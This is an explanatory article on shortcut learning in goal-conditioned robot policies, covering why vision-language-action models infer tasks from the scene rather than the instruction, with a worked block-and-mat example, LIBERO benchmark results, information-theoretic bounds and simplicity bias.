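# Why neural networks infer their goal from the scene instead of reading the goal input: simplicity bias, learning order and gradient starvation

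## What does it mean for a network to read its goal from the scene?

Many neural networks that control robots take an observation of the surroundings and a goal input, such as a written instruction or a task code, that specifies the task. If each kind of scene in the training data appears with only one task, the network can learn to choose its actions from the observation alone. It then performs well while scenes and goals are paired as they were in training, but does the wrong task when a familiar scene is paired with a different goal. Machine-learning researchers treat this as a case of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that correlates with the correct output in training but does not determine it.

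Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) give a clear example from a real robot arm in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They took π0, a robot-control network already trained on a large body of data, and trained it further on two sets of demonstrations, one pairing camera viewpoint A with instruction C and the other pairing viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. The network had received the full instruction, but during the further training the viewpoint had predicted the action just as well as the words had.

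### Policies, imitation and loss

A policy is a rule, here a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input. It is usually written π(*a* | *o*, *g*), the probability of action *a* given observation *o* and goal *g*. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) traces this form to work by Kaelbling in 1993.

Most of the policies at issue learn by imitation. People demonstrate each task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the recordings provide examples that each contain an observation, a goal and the action the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until its output on each example is close to the demonstrator's action. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that follow language, calls the most direct version of this method goal-conditioned behavioural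 cloning. Training checks only the action, so a network that produces the right action for a bad reason scores as well as one that produces it for a good reason.

The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the demonstrated actions. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times. A weight that doesn't affect the loss has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't change.

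A network that chooses between a few distinct actions outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains how to compute a loss from these scores. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With two actions, left and right, the probability of left depends only on *z*, the left logit minus the right logit, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct action. The margin *m* is the correct action's logit minus the highest logit among the other actions, so the network is correct when *m* is above zero. For two actions, the loss is log(1 + e^(−*m*)).

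At a margin of 0, the network favors neither option and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. It keeps falling after the choice becomes correct, but more and more slowly, as the slope of the curve shrinks from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.02 at a margin of 4. This definition of margin applies only to choices among separate options. Many robot policies output continuous movements and use other losses, but those losses also depend only on how the network's action compares with the demonstrator's.

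### A block, two mats and a background

A small task makes it possible to write out every case. A robot must place a block on one of two mats, blue or red, and four quantities describe the situation, each coded as +1 or −1:

- *g*, the instruction: +1 for "blue mat", −1 for "red mat"
- *l*, the layout: +1 if the blue mat lies on the left and the red one on the right, −1 if they lie the other way round
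- *c*, the background colour: +1 for brown, −1 for white
- *a*, the correct action: +1 for left, −1 for right

The correct action is *a* = *g* × *l*. If the instruction is "blue" and the blue mat is on the left, the block goes left. Changing only the instruction or only the layout sends it right, and changing both sends it left again. The background doesn't affect the correct action, but it matches that action in every training example, so *c* = *a*. This makes the background a scene cue, which is a feature of the observation that correlates with the goal in training but doesn't define it.

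Two solutions fit these data. The goal route combines the instruction with the layout and outputs *g* × *l*. The scene route outputs *c*.

| Case | Instruction (*g*) | Blue mat (*l*) | Background (*c*) | Goal route (correct) | Scene route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | blue, +1 | left, +1 | brown, +1 | left | left |
| Training 2 | blue, +1 | right, −1 | white, −1 | right | right |
| Training 3 | red, −1 | left, +1 | white, −1 | right | right |
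| Training 4 | red, −1 | right, −1 | brown, +1 | left | left |
| Crossed 1 | blue, +1 | left, +1 | white, −1 | left | right |
| Crossed 2 | blue, +1 | right, −1 | brown, +1 | right | left |
| Crossed 3 | red, −1 | left, +1 | brown, +1 | right | left |
| Crossed 4 | red, −1 | right, −1 | white, −1 | left | right |

Both routes give the correct answer on all four training cases. In the other four, the crossed cases, the scene cue points to one task and the goal input to the other, so the routes always disagree. In the first crossed case, the instruction is "blue" and the blue mat is on the left, but a network using the scene route puts the block on the right, on the red mat. The eight rows are all the possible combinations of *g*, *l* and *c*, so the training data cover half of the possible situations and omit every case that would distinguish the two routes.

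A network on the scene route doesn't need to work out the goal, because the background gives it the side directly. The goal can still be recovered from the scene, since *g* = *c* × *l* in training. For example, a brown background with the blue mat on the left appears only with the instruction "blue". The instruction alone doesn't predict the side, because "blue" goes with left in one training case and right in another. A network gains from the instruction only by combining it with the layout.

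A simpler variant keeps the layout fixed, with the blue mat always on the left. Then *l* = +1, and the instruction alone determines the correct action, *a* = *g*. This leaves two training cases (blue with brown, red with white) and two crossed ones. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) built this variant in a robot simulator in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, with 200 demonstrations for each mat. Each route now requires copying only one quantity. If a network still takes the scene route, the need to combine instruction and layout cannot be the reason. The remaining explanation is the difference between extracting a colour from an image and extracting a word from a sentence.

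Gerigk and colleagues express the distinction in general form by splitting the observation into task-relevant visual information *U*, such as where the block is, and an irrelevant cue *Z*. The intended policy chooses the action from *U* and the instructed task *T*, while the shortcut policy uses *Z* in place of *T*. Both policies depend on vision, because a robot has to see a block to grasp it.

To follow the goal route, a policy must use the current layout as well as the instruction. A network trained on the fixed layout may learn *a* = *g*, pass both crossed cases, and still move left for "blue" after someone has swapped the mats. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this behaviour, which they call an instruction shortcut, in π0 and its successor π0.5. When asked for a different object in a familiar scene, these policies mostly went to where that object had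 stood in training, whatever stood there now.

### Vision-language-action models and LIBERO

Most of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers build a VLA by training a vision-language model, a network already pretrained on images and text, on robot demonstrations. In some designs, the pretrained network produces the actions itself. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, outputs them as if they were words in its vocabulary. In other designs, such as π0, a separate module called an action expert produces the actions using the pretrained network's internal representations. In both cases, developers hope the pretraining gives the robot a grasp of language that no robot dataset is large enough to teach.

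The common test bed is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed for research on learning tasks one after another. Each task comes with an instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Current work mostly uses four suites of ten tasks:

- Spatial: the robot puts a black bowl on a plate, and two identical bowls are present, so the instruction identifies the right one by its position.
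- Object: each task asks for a different object to be picked up and placed.
- Goal: the same objects stand in the same arrangement in every task, and only the aim differs.
- Long: the tasks have several stages. (Liu and colleagues took these ten from a larger suite of 100.)

In the Goal suite, one scene therefore serves several tasks. With the same stove, drawer and bowl in view, the instruction may be to put the bowl on the stove or in the drawer. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that each scene in the other three suites corresponds to a single task, and the arrangement of objects can itself act as the scene cue.

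Models score very high on LIBERO. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six open models on the standard tasks and found averages between 96.5% and 98.1%. Researchers also rely heavily on these scores. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers reporting LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. But the test tasks are the same as the training tasks. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, note that developers fine-tune each released OpenVLA model on ten fixed instruction strings per suite and evaluate it on exactly the same ten. The benchmark contains only cases like those in the first four rows of the block task's table.

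Two experiments without instructions show how little such a score can establish. Lian and colleagues trained a vision-only policy without instructions and compared it with a VLA of the same design. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from trained VLAs at test time. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
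|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian's VLA | present | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |
| Lian's vision-only policy | absent from training and test | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (a later OpenVLA variant) | present | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | removed at test | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5 | present | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | removed at test | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
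| π0 | present | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | removed at test | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

On Object, a policy that has never seen an instruction does as well as one that has. On Goal it succeeds about one time in ten, as would a robot that always carried out the same one of the ten tasks. Lian's policy shows that the scene is enough for the task in three suites, so a policy could rely on the scene there, but it cannot show whether a policy that also receives the instruction relies on the scene or the instruction. Fang's experiment comes closer to showing this, but a missing instruction is itself an unfamiliar input, and part of π0's collapse may simply be disruption from that. The result is also not settled. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also found OpenVLA-OFT almost unaffected on Object by a blank instruction, but it reported a significant loss only on Long, which is hard to reconcile with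 the design of Goal, where nothing in the scene distinguishes the tasks.

Even a high score on Goal shows only that some goal input affected the network's actions, not that the network processed language. Jiang and colleagues trained a network of about 90 million parameters that scored 98.8% on Goal with no language component. It looked up a learned code for each task by the task's number.

### Crossed cases and the shortcut rate

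The more direct test keeps the instruction but makes it conflict with the scene. Gerigk and colleagues train a policy on two pairings of task and cue, then test it with the cues swapped, so that only the combinations are new. They define the shortcut rate as the share of swapped episodes in which the policy attempts the task that was paired with the cue in training. In the block task, they score an attempt by which of the robot's two grippers closes nearest to the block. In a LIBERO task with two bowls, they record which bowl is nearer to the gripper when it first closes.

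The shortcut rate measures how often a robot fails by doing the other task, which the success rate alone cannot show. An episode cannot count as both a success and a shortcut, but it can be neither, as when the arm stalls or drops the block. In one of Gerigk's tests, π0 had a success rate of 0% and a shortcut rate of 99%, while SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, had 10% and 0%. The shortcut rates show that only π0 was systematically doing the other task, although the success rates alone make both models look as if they had missed the instruction.

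A related test by Li and colleagues gives a policy the instruction for a different task in the same scene and measures how much its success rate falls. OpenVLA-OFT lost all of its success on the Goal suite. The original OpenVLA, built on the same pretrained network and trained on the same demonstrations, depended on the instruction for nearly all of its success on every suite, including those where the scene would have been enough. So a network can learn to use the instruction even when the training data would let it rely on the scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, added a visual tag that identified the task in every training frame, but the policy never learned to use it. They attribute this to the language input already fitting the data.

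### Three candidate causes

An explanation has to account for both the scene route's frequent success and these exceptions. One possible cause is the training data. If the observation already determines the action, the goal input adds no information about it (their conditional mutual information given the observation is zero), and no example favours the goal route over the scene route. The network may also be biased towards features that are easy to extract, so that it relies on a background colour or a camera angle instead of an instruction that predicts the action equally well. A third possible cause is gradient starvation, in which the feature learned first makes the training loss so small that too little gradient remains for the network to learn the other.

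## Can the training data tell the two routes apart?

The training data cannot distinguish the two routes if the observation determines the goal in every training example. In that case, for every policy that uses the goal input, there is another that ignores it and chooses the same action on every example, so both have the same loss. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the two policies also choose the same actions on the new examples.

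### An exact tie

Suppose a function *f* recovers the goal from the observation throughout the training data, so that *g* = *f*(*o*). Take any goal-conditioned policy π(*a* | *o*, *g*) and put *f*(*o*) in place of *g*. The result depends on the observation alone:

π′(*a* | *o*) = π(*a* | *o*, *f*(*o*))

On a training example, *f*(*o*) equals *g*, so π′ gives every action the same probability as π. Any loss that compares the network's output with the demonstration, such as cross-entropy or squared error on continuous movements, is therefore the same for both policies. They can differ only in crossed cases, where *g* ≠ *f*(*o*).

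In the block task, *f*(*o*) = *c* × *l*. The goal route outputs *g* × *l*, and replacing *g* with *f*(*o*) gives *c* × *l* × *l*. Since *l* is either +1 or −1, *l* × *l* = 1 and the output is *c*. The goal-ignoring counterpart of the goal route is therefore the scene route.

The goal route and the scene route are two of 16 rules that fit the training data perfectly. A rule for the block task assigns left or right to each of the eight combinations of instruction, layout and background. The training data fix four of those assignments and leave the four crossed cases open, which allows 2⁴ = 16 rules. Only the goal route ignores the background, and only the scene route ignores the instruction. The other 14 rules depend on both, and they get one, two or three of the crossed cases right. For example, a network could follow the instruction when the blue mat is on the left and the background when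 it is on the right.

The argument assumes that the network can compute *f*, which isn't guaranteed. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the standard mathematical sense, they carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but someone who cannot decrypt them learns nothing. Similarly, a scene might determine the goal through a pattern too intricate for a given network to extract, and the tie would then hold in theory but not for that network. Background colours and camera angles are not too intricate to extract, and the vision-only policies that succeed on three of the four LIBERO suites must be getting the information they need from the images.

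### When the scene almost determines the goal

In real datasets, the pairing between observations and goals is rarely perfect, so the two routes are only approximately tied. How close the tie is depends on the entropy *H*(*g* | *o*), the average uncertainty about the goal that remains once the observation is known. This entropy is zero when the observation determines the goal. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

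Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, work out what a policy loses by ignoring the instruction. The derivation applies to log-loss, another name for the cross-entropy loss:

1. The lowest average log-loss a policy can reach equals the entropy of the action given the policy's inputs. With the instruction this is *H*(*a* | *o*, *g*), and without it *H*(*a* | *o*).
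2. The difference between these is, by definition, the conditional mutual information *I*(*a*; *g* | *o*). It is the cost of ignoring the instruction.
3. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals *H*(*g* | *o*) − *H*(*g* | *o*, *a*).
4. Instructions come from a discrete set, so *H*(*g* | *o*, *a*) cannot be negative. Hence *I*(*a*; *g* | *o*) ≤ *H*(*g* | *o*).

The best vision-only policy is therefore at most *H*(*g* | *o*) worse than the best policy with instructions. Lian and colleagues rely on the same inequality, and *APT* (2026) repeats the argument for VLAs whose action expert starts from random weights.

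Suppose the background in the block task matches the correct side in 95% of demonstrations instead of all of them, so the scene reveals a two-way goal 95% of the time. Then

*H*(*g* | *o*) = −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.049 + 0.150 ≈ 0.20 nats, or 0.29 bits.

In this example, the best vision-only policy's extra loss equals the bound, because the layout and the action together reveal the instruction and *H*(*g* | *o*, *a*) is zero. A policy that guesses between left and right has a loss of 0.69 nats. The best vision-only policy gives the side that matches the background a probability of 95%, which lowers the loss to 0.20, and a policy on the goal route can approach 0. So the background alone provides about 71% of the possible improvement. The crossed cases are 5% of the demonstrations but account for three quarters of the remaining 0.20, because the vision-only policy has a loss of about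 3.0 nats on each one. If the background matched in 99% of demonstrations, the bound would be only 0.056 nats.

The incentive to use the instruction can also be well below the bound. Two tasks in one kitchen might both begin with the robot reaching for the same bowl, which it then puts on the stove in one task and in a drawer in the other. While the robot reaches, the goal is uncertain, but the correct action is the same for both tasks, so the instruction doesn't help predict it.

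Two policies with similar losses can still behave very differently. The vision-only policy in the 95% example has a loss within 0.20 nats of the best possible policy's, but it gets every crossed case wrong if it always takes its more probable action.

### The movement reveals the task

Robot demonstrations have another source of redundancy that the block task leaves out. Each example in the block task is a single choice, but a real demonstration may have hundreds of frames. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) describes training data in which every timestep of an episode carries the same instruction. Xu and colleagues point to the resulting imbalance, in which each instruction is paired with many different images and actions.

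Once the arm has started towards one object, its position shows which task is under way. Suppose two equally likely tasks share a starting scene, and the images don't show which task it is until after the first 5 of 100 frames. The uncertainty about the task is 0.69 nats in each of the first 5 frames and zero in the rest, so it averages 0.035 nats per frame. That is lower than in the 95% example, even though nothing in the starting scene identifies the task.

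Chen, Tian and colleagues, in *ReSteer*, a paper at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, tested when images reveal the task. They trained a linear classifier to identify the task from a policy's internal representation of the camera images, without the instruction. On ten tasks from LIBERO's Object suite, with frames from all stages of the movement, it was right 95.8% of the time. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a ceiling on entropy, puts the remaining uncertainty at no more than about 0.27 nats, compared with 2.30 nats for ten equally likely tasks. (The test used only about 100 samples, so these figures are rough.)

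Since the scenes in the Object suite differ between tasks, that result doesn't separate the effect of the starting scene from that of the movement. Chen and colleagues separated the two in a second test by comparing two runs that started from the same scene and diverged because the instructions differed. The classifier could distinguish the runs only after the robot had grasped or moved something.

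If this redundancy affects what networks learn, a policy should follow its instruction at the start of a task and stop responding to it later. Chen and colleagues tested this on the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene. They let a policy begin one task, changed the instruction partway through, and recorded how often it completed the new task. They call the average success rate the policy's steerability.

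| Policy | Steerability |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.252 |
| MolmoACT (another open VLA) | 0.295 |
| π0.5 | 0.403 |

All three complete more than 90% of the tasks when the instruction stays the same. They must be using the instruction early on, because at the start nothing else distinguishes the tasks. Like the 14 mixed rules of the block task, they probably rely on the instruction in some states and on the scene in others. But a low steerability score doesn't prove that a policy ignores the new instruction. No demonstration of the plate task shows a robot already holding a bottle, so a robot told to move a plate while holding one may fail because it lacks the skill.

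To separate the two, one can look at the actions themselves. Chen and colleagues freeze the robot's state, give the policy each instruction in turn, sample 32 short action sequences for each, and estimate

*I*(*A*; *L* | *S* = *s*) = *H*(*A* | *S* = *s*) − *H*(*A* | *S* = *s*, *L*),

where *A* is the action, *L* the instruction and *S* the state. The value is near zero if the policy produces the same spread of actions whatever the instruction, and larger if different instructions lead to different actions.

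This looks like the quantity in the bound, but the bound uses each observation only with the instructions that accompany it in the dataset, while here the researchers combine each state with every instruction. In the block task, *I*(*a*; *g* | *o*) is zero for both routes on the original training data, because the observation already determines the goal. If both instructions are equally likely in every scene, it stays at zero for the scene route and rises to 0.69 nats for the goal route. Measuring it this way on the trained policy can therefore show which route the policy uses, which the training data could not.

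Chen and colleagues also prove that a policy needs a minimum value of this measure to be steerable. For two instructions, the measure equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the action distributions they produce. If switching tasks requires these distributions to differ by at least ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions), the measure must be at least ε²/2. Even a high value doesn't guarantee a successful switch, because the policy may respond to the instruction with the wrong action. The measure's correlation with steerability was *r* = 0.74 across the policies tested and above 0.9 among variants of π0.5.

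In the run Chen and colleagues plot, the low values cluster in the middle of the movement, when the arm is reaching or carrying something, and the high values tend to occur near decision points. We would expect roughly this pattern if the network used the instruction only where the training data required it. They then generated new demonstrations starting from low-value states, so that similar states appeared with different instructions. On a real robot, steering success rose from 33% to 73%, while success on single tasks fell from 90% to 85%.

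### What LangForce found with vision-only policies

Lian and colleagues, who introduced the LangForce training method, make the most developed case that robot datasets let networks ignore language. They ran three experiments with a VLA built on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, and in each they trained a second copy with the instruction masked.

The first comparison used RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot. The vision-only policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the full model in 47.8%. In the second, the LIBERO comparison, the vision-only policy came within 8 points of the full model on every suite except Goal, where it scored 9.8% against 97.4%. The bound explains this contrast. If a scene always comes with the same task, it leaves no uncertainty about the task. A starting scene shared by ten equally likely tasks leaves 2.30 nats, more than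 eleven times the figure for the 95% example.

The third experiment used BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot demonstrations. The vision-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model, even though one might expect these datasets to have enough variety to break the link between scene and task. The vision-only policy then succeeded in almost none of the trials on SimplerEnv, a simulator whose images look different from the training data.

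Lian and colleagues call the two training losses comparable, but 0.13 is more than 60% larger than 0.08. Both losses measure the squared error of a flow-matching model, which learns to turn random noise into an action step by step. Because they are not log-losses, one cannot compare the gap of 0.05 with an entropy in nats. The third experiment does show that a model can fit even varied real-world data fairly well from images alone.

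They go further and conclude that models trained on such data degenerate into vision-only policies. Their own results count against this as a general claim. On SimplerEnv, the vision-only policy fails almost every time, but the full model they use as a baseline succeeds in 55.2% of trials, so it must be using the instruction. The full model must also be using the instruction on the Goal suite, because the vision-only policy usually fails there.

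RoboCasa fits their conclusion better, but the averages hide large differences between tasks. The vision-only policy succeeded in 70% of trials when moving a bottle to a cabinet, compared with 46% for the full model. When moving an object from a plate to a bowl, the vision-only policy succeeded in 26% and the full model in 60%. Some of this variation is noise, since each task had 50 trials, and two separately trained networks will differ anyway. Still, equal averages are weak evidence that two policies choose their actions in the same way.

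The theoretical part of Lian and colleagues' argument has a similar gap. They write that when the scene determines the instruction, the vanishing mutual information prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction beyond what the scene already captures. But a model that takes the goal route depends completely on the instruction, and it also has zero mutual information on perfectly paired data. In Li and colleagues' tests, for example, OpenVLA needed the instruction for nearly all of its success, including on suites where the scene would have been enough.

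### What a good vision-only policy shows

Language researchers had this argument some years earlier, about a task called natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers that received only the hypothesis did surprisingly well, because the people who wrote the examples had left clues in the wording. Many researchers took this as a sign that models trained on both sentences were not using the premise.

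In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models use the premise when the hypothesis alone often predicts the answer. On the SNLI dataset, a model given only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, and the full model, given both, was right 91% of the time. They then took examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had classified correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer. The full model gave the new answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, and in 42% of cases for the change from "neither" to "implies".

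In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) extended the test to ten datasets, including some that combine images with text. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of another, randomly chosen example and checked whether the prediction changed. Their results were less reassuring than Srikanth and Rudinger's, because some full models did rely on the clues, to a degree that depended mainly on the dataset. They swapped the part instead of deleting it because a model may react to the gap itself. For the same reason, crossed cases are a better test for robots than blank instructions.

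A successful vision-only policy therefore doesn't show whether the full model relies on the scene. The language results give only limited grounds for optimism about robots, though. On SNLI the clues led to the right answer only 70% of the time, so the full model could reduce its error on the remaining 30% of examples by learning to use the premise. When nearly every frame of robot data reveals the task, the model has much less error left to reduce by learning to use the goal input.

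### Adding a preference that the data lack

If two policies have the same loss on the demonstrations, an extra term in the training objective can decide between them. In the block task, suppose the developer adds a penalty whenever replacing "blue" with "red", or the reverse, doesn't change the policy's action. Both routes fit the four training cases perfectly, but only the scene route incurs the penalty, and it does so every time. The goal route therefore has the lower total loss, however small the penalty's weight.

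In this task the penalty even eliminates the 14 mixed rules. The training data fix the action for one instruction in each scene, and the penalty requires the other instruction to produce the opposite action, which is always the correct one. The developer doesn't have to demonstrate any crossed cases, but does have to know in advance that the instruction should matter. This also works only because there are just two actions. With ten tasks, knowing that the robot should do something different would still leave nine possibilities.

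LangForce adds a term based on the logarithm of the ratio between the policy with the instruction and the policy without it:

log [π(*a* | *o*, *g*) / *p*(*a* | *o*)] = log *p*(*g* | *o*, *a*) − log *p*(*g* | *o*)

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The left side is zero if the instruction makes no difference to the action. The right side is positive if watching the action helps someone who has already seen the scene guess the instruction.

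To estimate these quantities in one network, Lian and colleagues add 64 learned elements, called latent action queries, to the vision-language model's input, and pass only the model's output at those positions to the action module. Each input element can draw only on earlier ones. In the first pass, the queries come between the images and the instruction, so they depend only on the images, while in the second they come after the instruction and depend on both. Training combines the action losses from the two passes with the ratio term. In operation, the robot uses only the second pass, so the method doesn't slow it down.

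Among the simulated tests, success improved most on SimplerEnv. The gains in the two real-robot tests were larger still:

| Test | Baseline | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| Real robot, picking and placing four vegetables | 59.2% | 80.8% |
| Real robot, one block of an unseen colour | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

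Less than half of the SimplerEnv gain comes from the ratio term. Adding the queries alone raised success from 55.2% to 57.5%. Using both passes without the ratio term raised it to 61.3%, and the ratio term added the last 5.2 points. Lian and colleagues also tried training the network to predict the instruction from the scene, which helped very little (56.9%). They note that such training can strengthen the link between scene and instruction.

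It is less clear why the ratio term works. On perfectly paired data, *p*(*g* | *o*) is 1, so its logarithm is 0. Since log *p*(*g* | *o*, *a*) cannot be above 0, the exact log ratio cannot be positive, and even the goal route gets no reward. Any effect must come from imperfect pairing or from how the method approximates the two probabilities. In practice, the method computes the numerator, *p*(*g* | *o*, *a*), in the pass where the queries depend only on the images. The term therefore rewards the network for extracting image features that help predict the instruction, which is different from rewarding a policy for obeying it.

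Lian and colleagues offer one direct measurement of the effect, on the Goal suite. LangForce predicts the instruction from the scene less well than the baseline does (9.47 against 8.51 nats per token, a token being a word or part of one), which they interpret as preserved uncertainty about the task. But with ten possible instructions, the true uncertainty about the whole sentence is at most 2.30 nats. Both figures are so far above this that they mostly reflect how badly the two networks predict text after robot training, so the success rates are better evidence for the method.

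An earlier remedy came from meta-learning, where a network receives a few worked examples of a new task and has to apply them to a new input. The worked examples correspond to the goal input. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed that the network can ignore the examples if the new input already reveals the task. The paper defines complete memorization as *I*(*ŷ*; *D* | *x*, θ) = 0, which means that the prediction *ŷ* does not depend on the worked examples *D*, given the input *x* and the network's weights θ.

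In one experiment, a network had to estimate how far an object in an image had turned from its standard position, and only the worked examples showed a new object's standard position. With just 50 training objects, the network could recognise each one and memorise its standard position, but it then failed on the 15 test objects. To discourage memorising, Yin and colleagues penalised the information stored in the weights that don't process the worked examples. For one common method, conditional neural processes, this cut the mean squared error on new objects from 8.48 to 2.89. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises all large weights alike, reduced it only to 6.86.

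### Which of the tied policies does training produce?

None of this shows that a network will take the scene route when the data allow it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) mainly study how to train AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but one of their results applies to training in general. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. The block task is ambiguous between "put the block on the mat named in the instruction" and "go left on brown and right on white". If the two objectives diverge sharply outside training, and the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong objective.

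The result describes what may happen, and it assumes that the method doesn't favor any successful agent over another. But gradient descent reaches some solutions far more readily than others, because it starts from particular weights, often pretrained ones, and changes them in small steps.

Xu and colleagues bridge this gap in one sentence, where they write that the network learns a vision-only policy because it is simpler than one that also uses language. They don't prove this step or define "simple". They are in effect appealing to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest features that predict the output.

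Yin and colleagues assume the opposite, that the solution that ignores the task information is more complex, because its weights have to store the answer to every training task, while the other solution can read each task from its input. Their remedy depends on this assumption, and its success suggests that they were right about their own experiments. Both views can be right, because a solution can be complex in the computation it performs or in the information it stores. In the block task, the scene route copies one quantity, while the goal route has to multiply two. But a robot trained in a thousand scenes would have to store which task belongs to each scene to do without instructions, and using the instructions might be easier for a network that already understands language.

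In the object-rotation experiment, Yin and colleagues found that training could produce either a solution that used the worked examples or one that ignored them. The solutions that ignored them had lower training error. Which kind a run reached depended partly on its random starting weights and the random order of the training data.

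## Do networks prefer the simplest feature that works?

Small networks trained on constructed data often prefer the simplest feature that works, and sometimes ignore every other feature. Robotics researchers use this result to explain why policies infer the goal from the scene. *APT*, for example, calls a vision-only policy simpler because it doesn't depend on the instruction, and concludes that gradient descent is biased towards it. But a policy that follows the instruction and ignores the background also leaves out an input. In the block task with a fixed layout, each policy needs only one input, so the two are equally simple by that measure.

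### What makes a feature simple

Researchers don't agree on how to measure simplicity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several measures, including the number of parameters a model needs to learn a feature, how rapidly the feature varies with the input, and the length of its shortest description. The experiments most relevant to inferring the goal from the scene use other measures.

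A classifier divides the possible inputs into regions, and the border between them is its decision boundary. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces this boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. In the block task, the background needs one piece, which separates brown from white. The goal route needs two, because plotting the instruction against the layout puts "left" at two opposite corners of a square and "right" at the other two, and no single straight line separates them.

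Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measure how easily a feature can be decoded before training. They pass inputs through a network with random weights and train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the network's activations. The more accurate the classifier, the easier the feature. Unlike the number of linear pieces, this measure depends on the network as well as the data.

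Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability, which earlier work had often mixed. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the correct output in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input, regardless of predictivity. They propose that amplification and nesting affect availability. Amplification is the strength of the feature's trace in the input. It increases if the feature has a larger numerical range or appears in many places at once, so a background that fills most of an image has high amplification. Nesting is the number of layers of nonlinear transformation that a network would have to undo to recover the feature. It is high for a fact that one can only work out by combining several parts of the input.

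### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. Each input has 50 coordinates, and any one of them is enough to predict whether the example is positive or negative. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one cut separates them. In a *k*-slab coordinate, positive and negative examples occupy *k* alternating bands, so a classifier needs *k* − 1 cuts. One dataset has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and another has one five-slab coordinate and 49 seven-slab coordinates.

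To find out which features a trained network used, they randomised some coordinates and left the rest unchanged. They replaced each randomised coordinate's value with one drawn from another example, which keeps the value realistic but breaks its connection to the label. This resembles a test on crossed cases, except that a randomised feature still agrees with the correct answer about half the time.

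Randomising the simplest coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising all the others at once didn't change their predictions and left the distribution of their raw scores essentially the same. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. In the most extreme test, the data had one linear feature and 249 complex ones, and a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the linear one. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so the complex features weren't too hard to learn.

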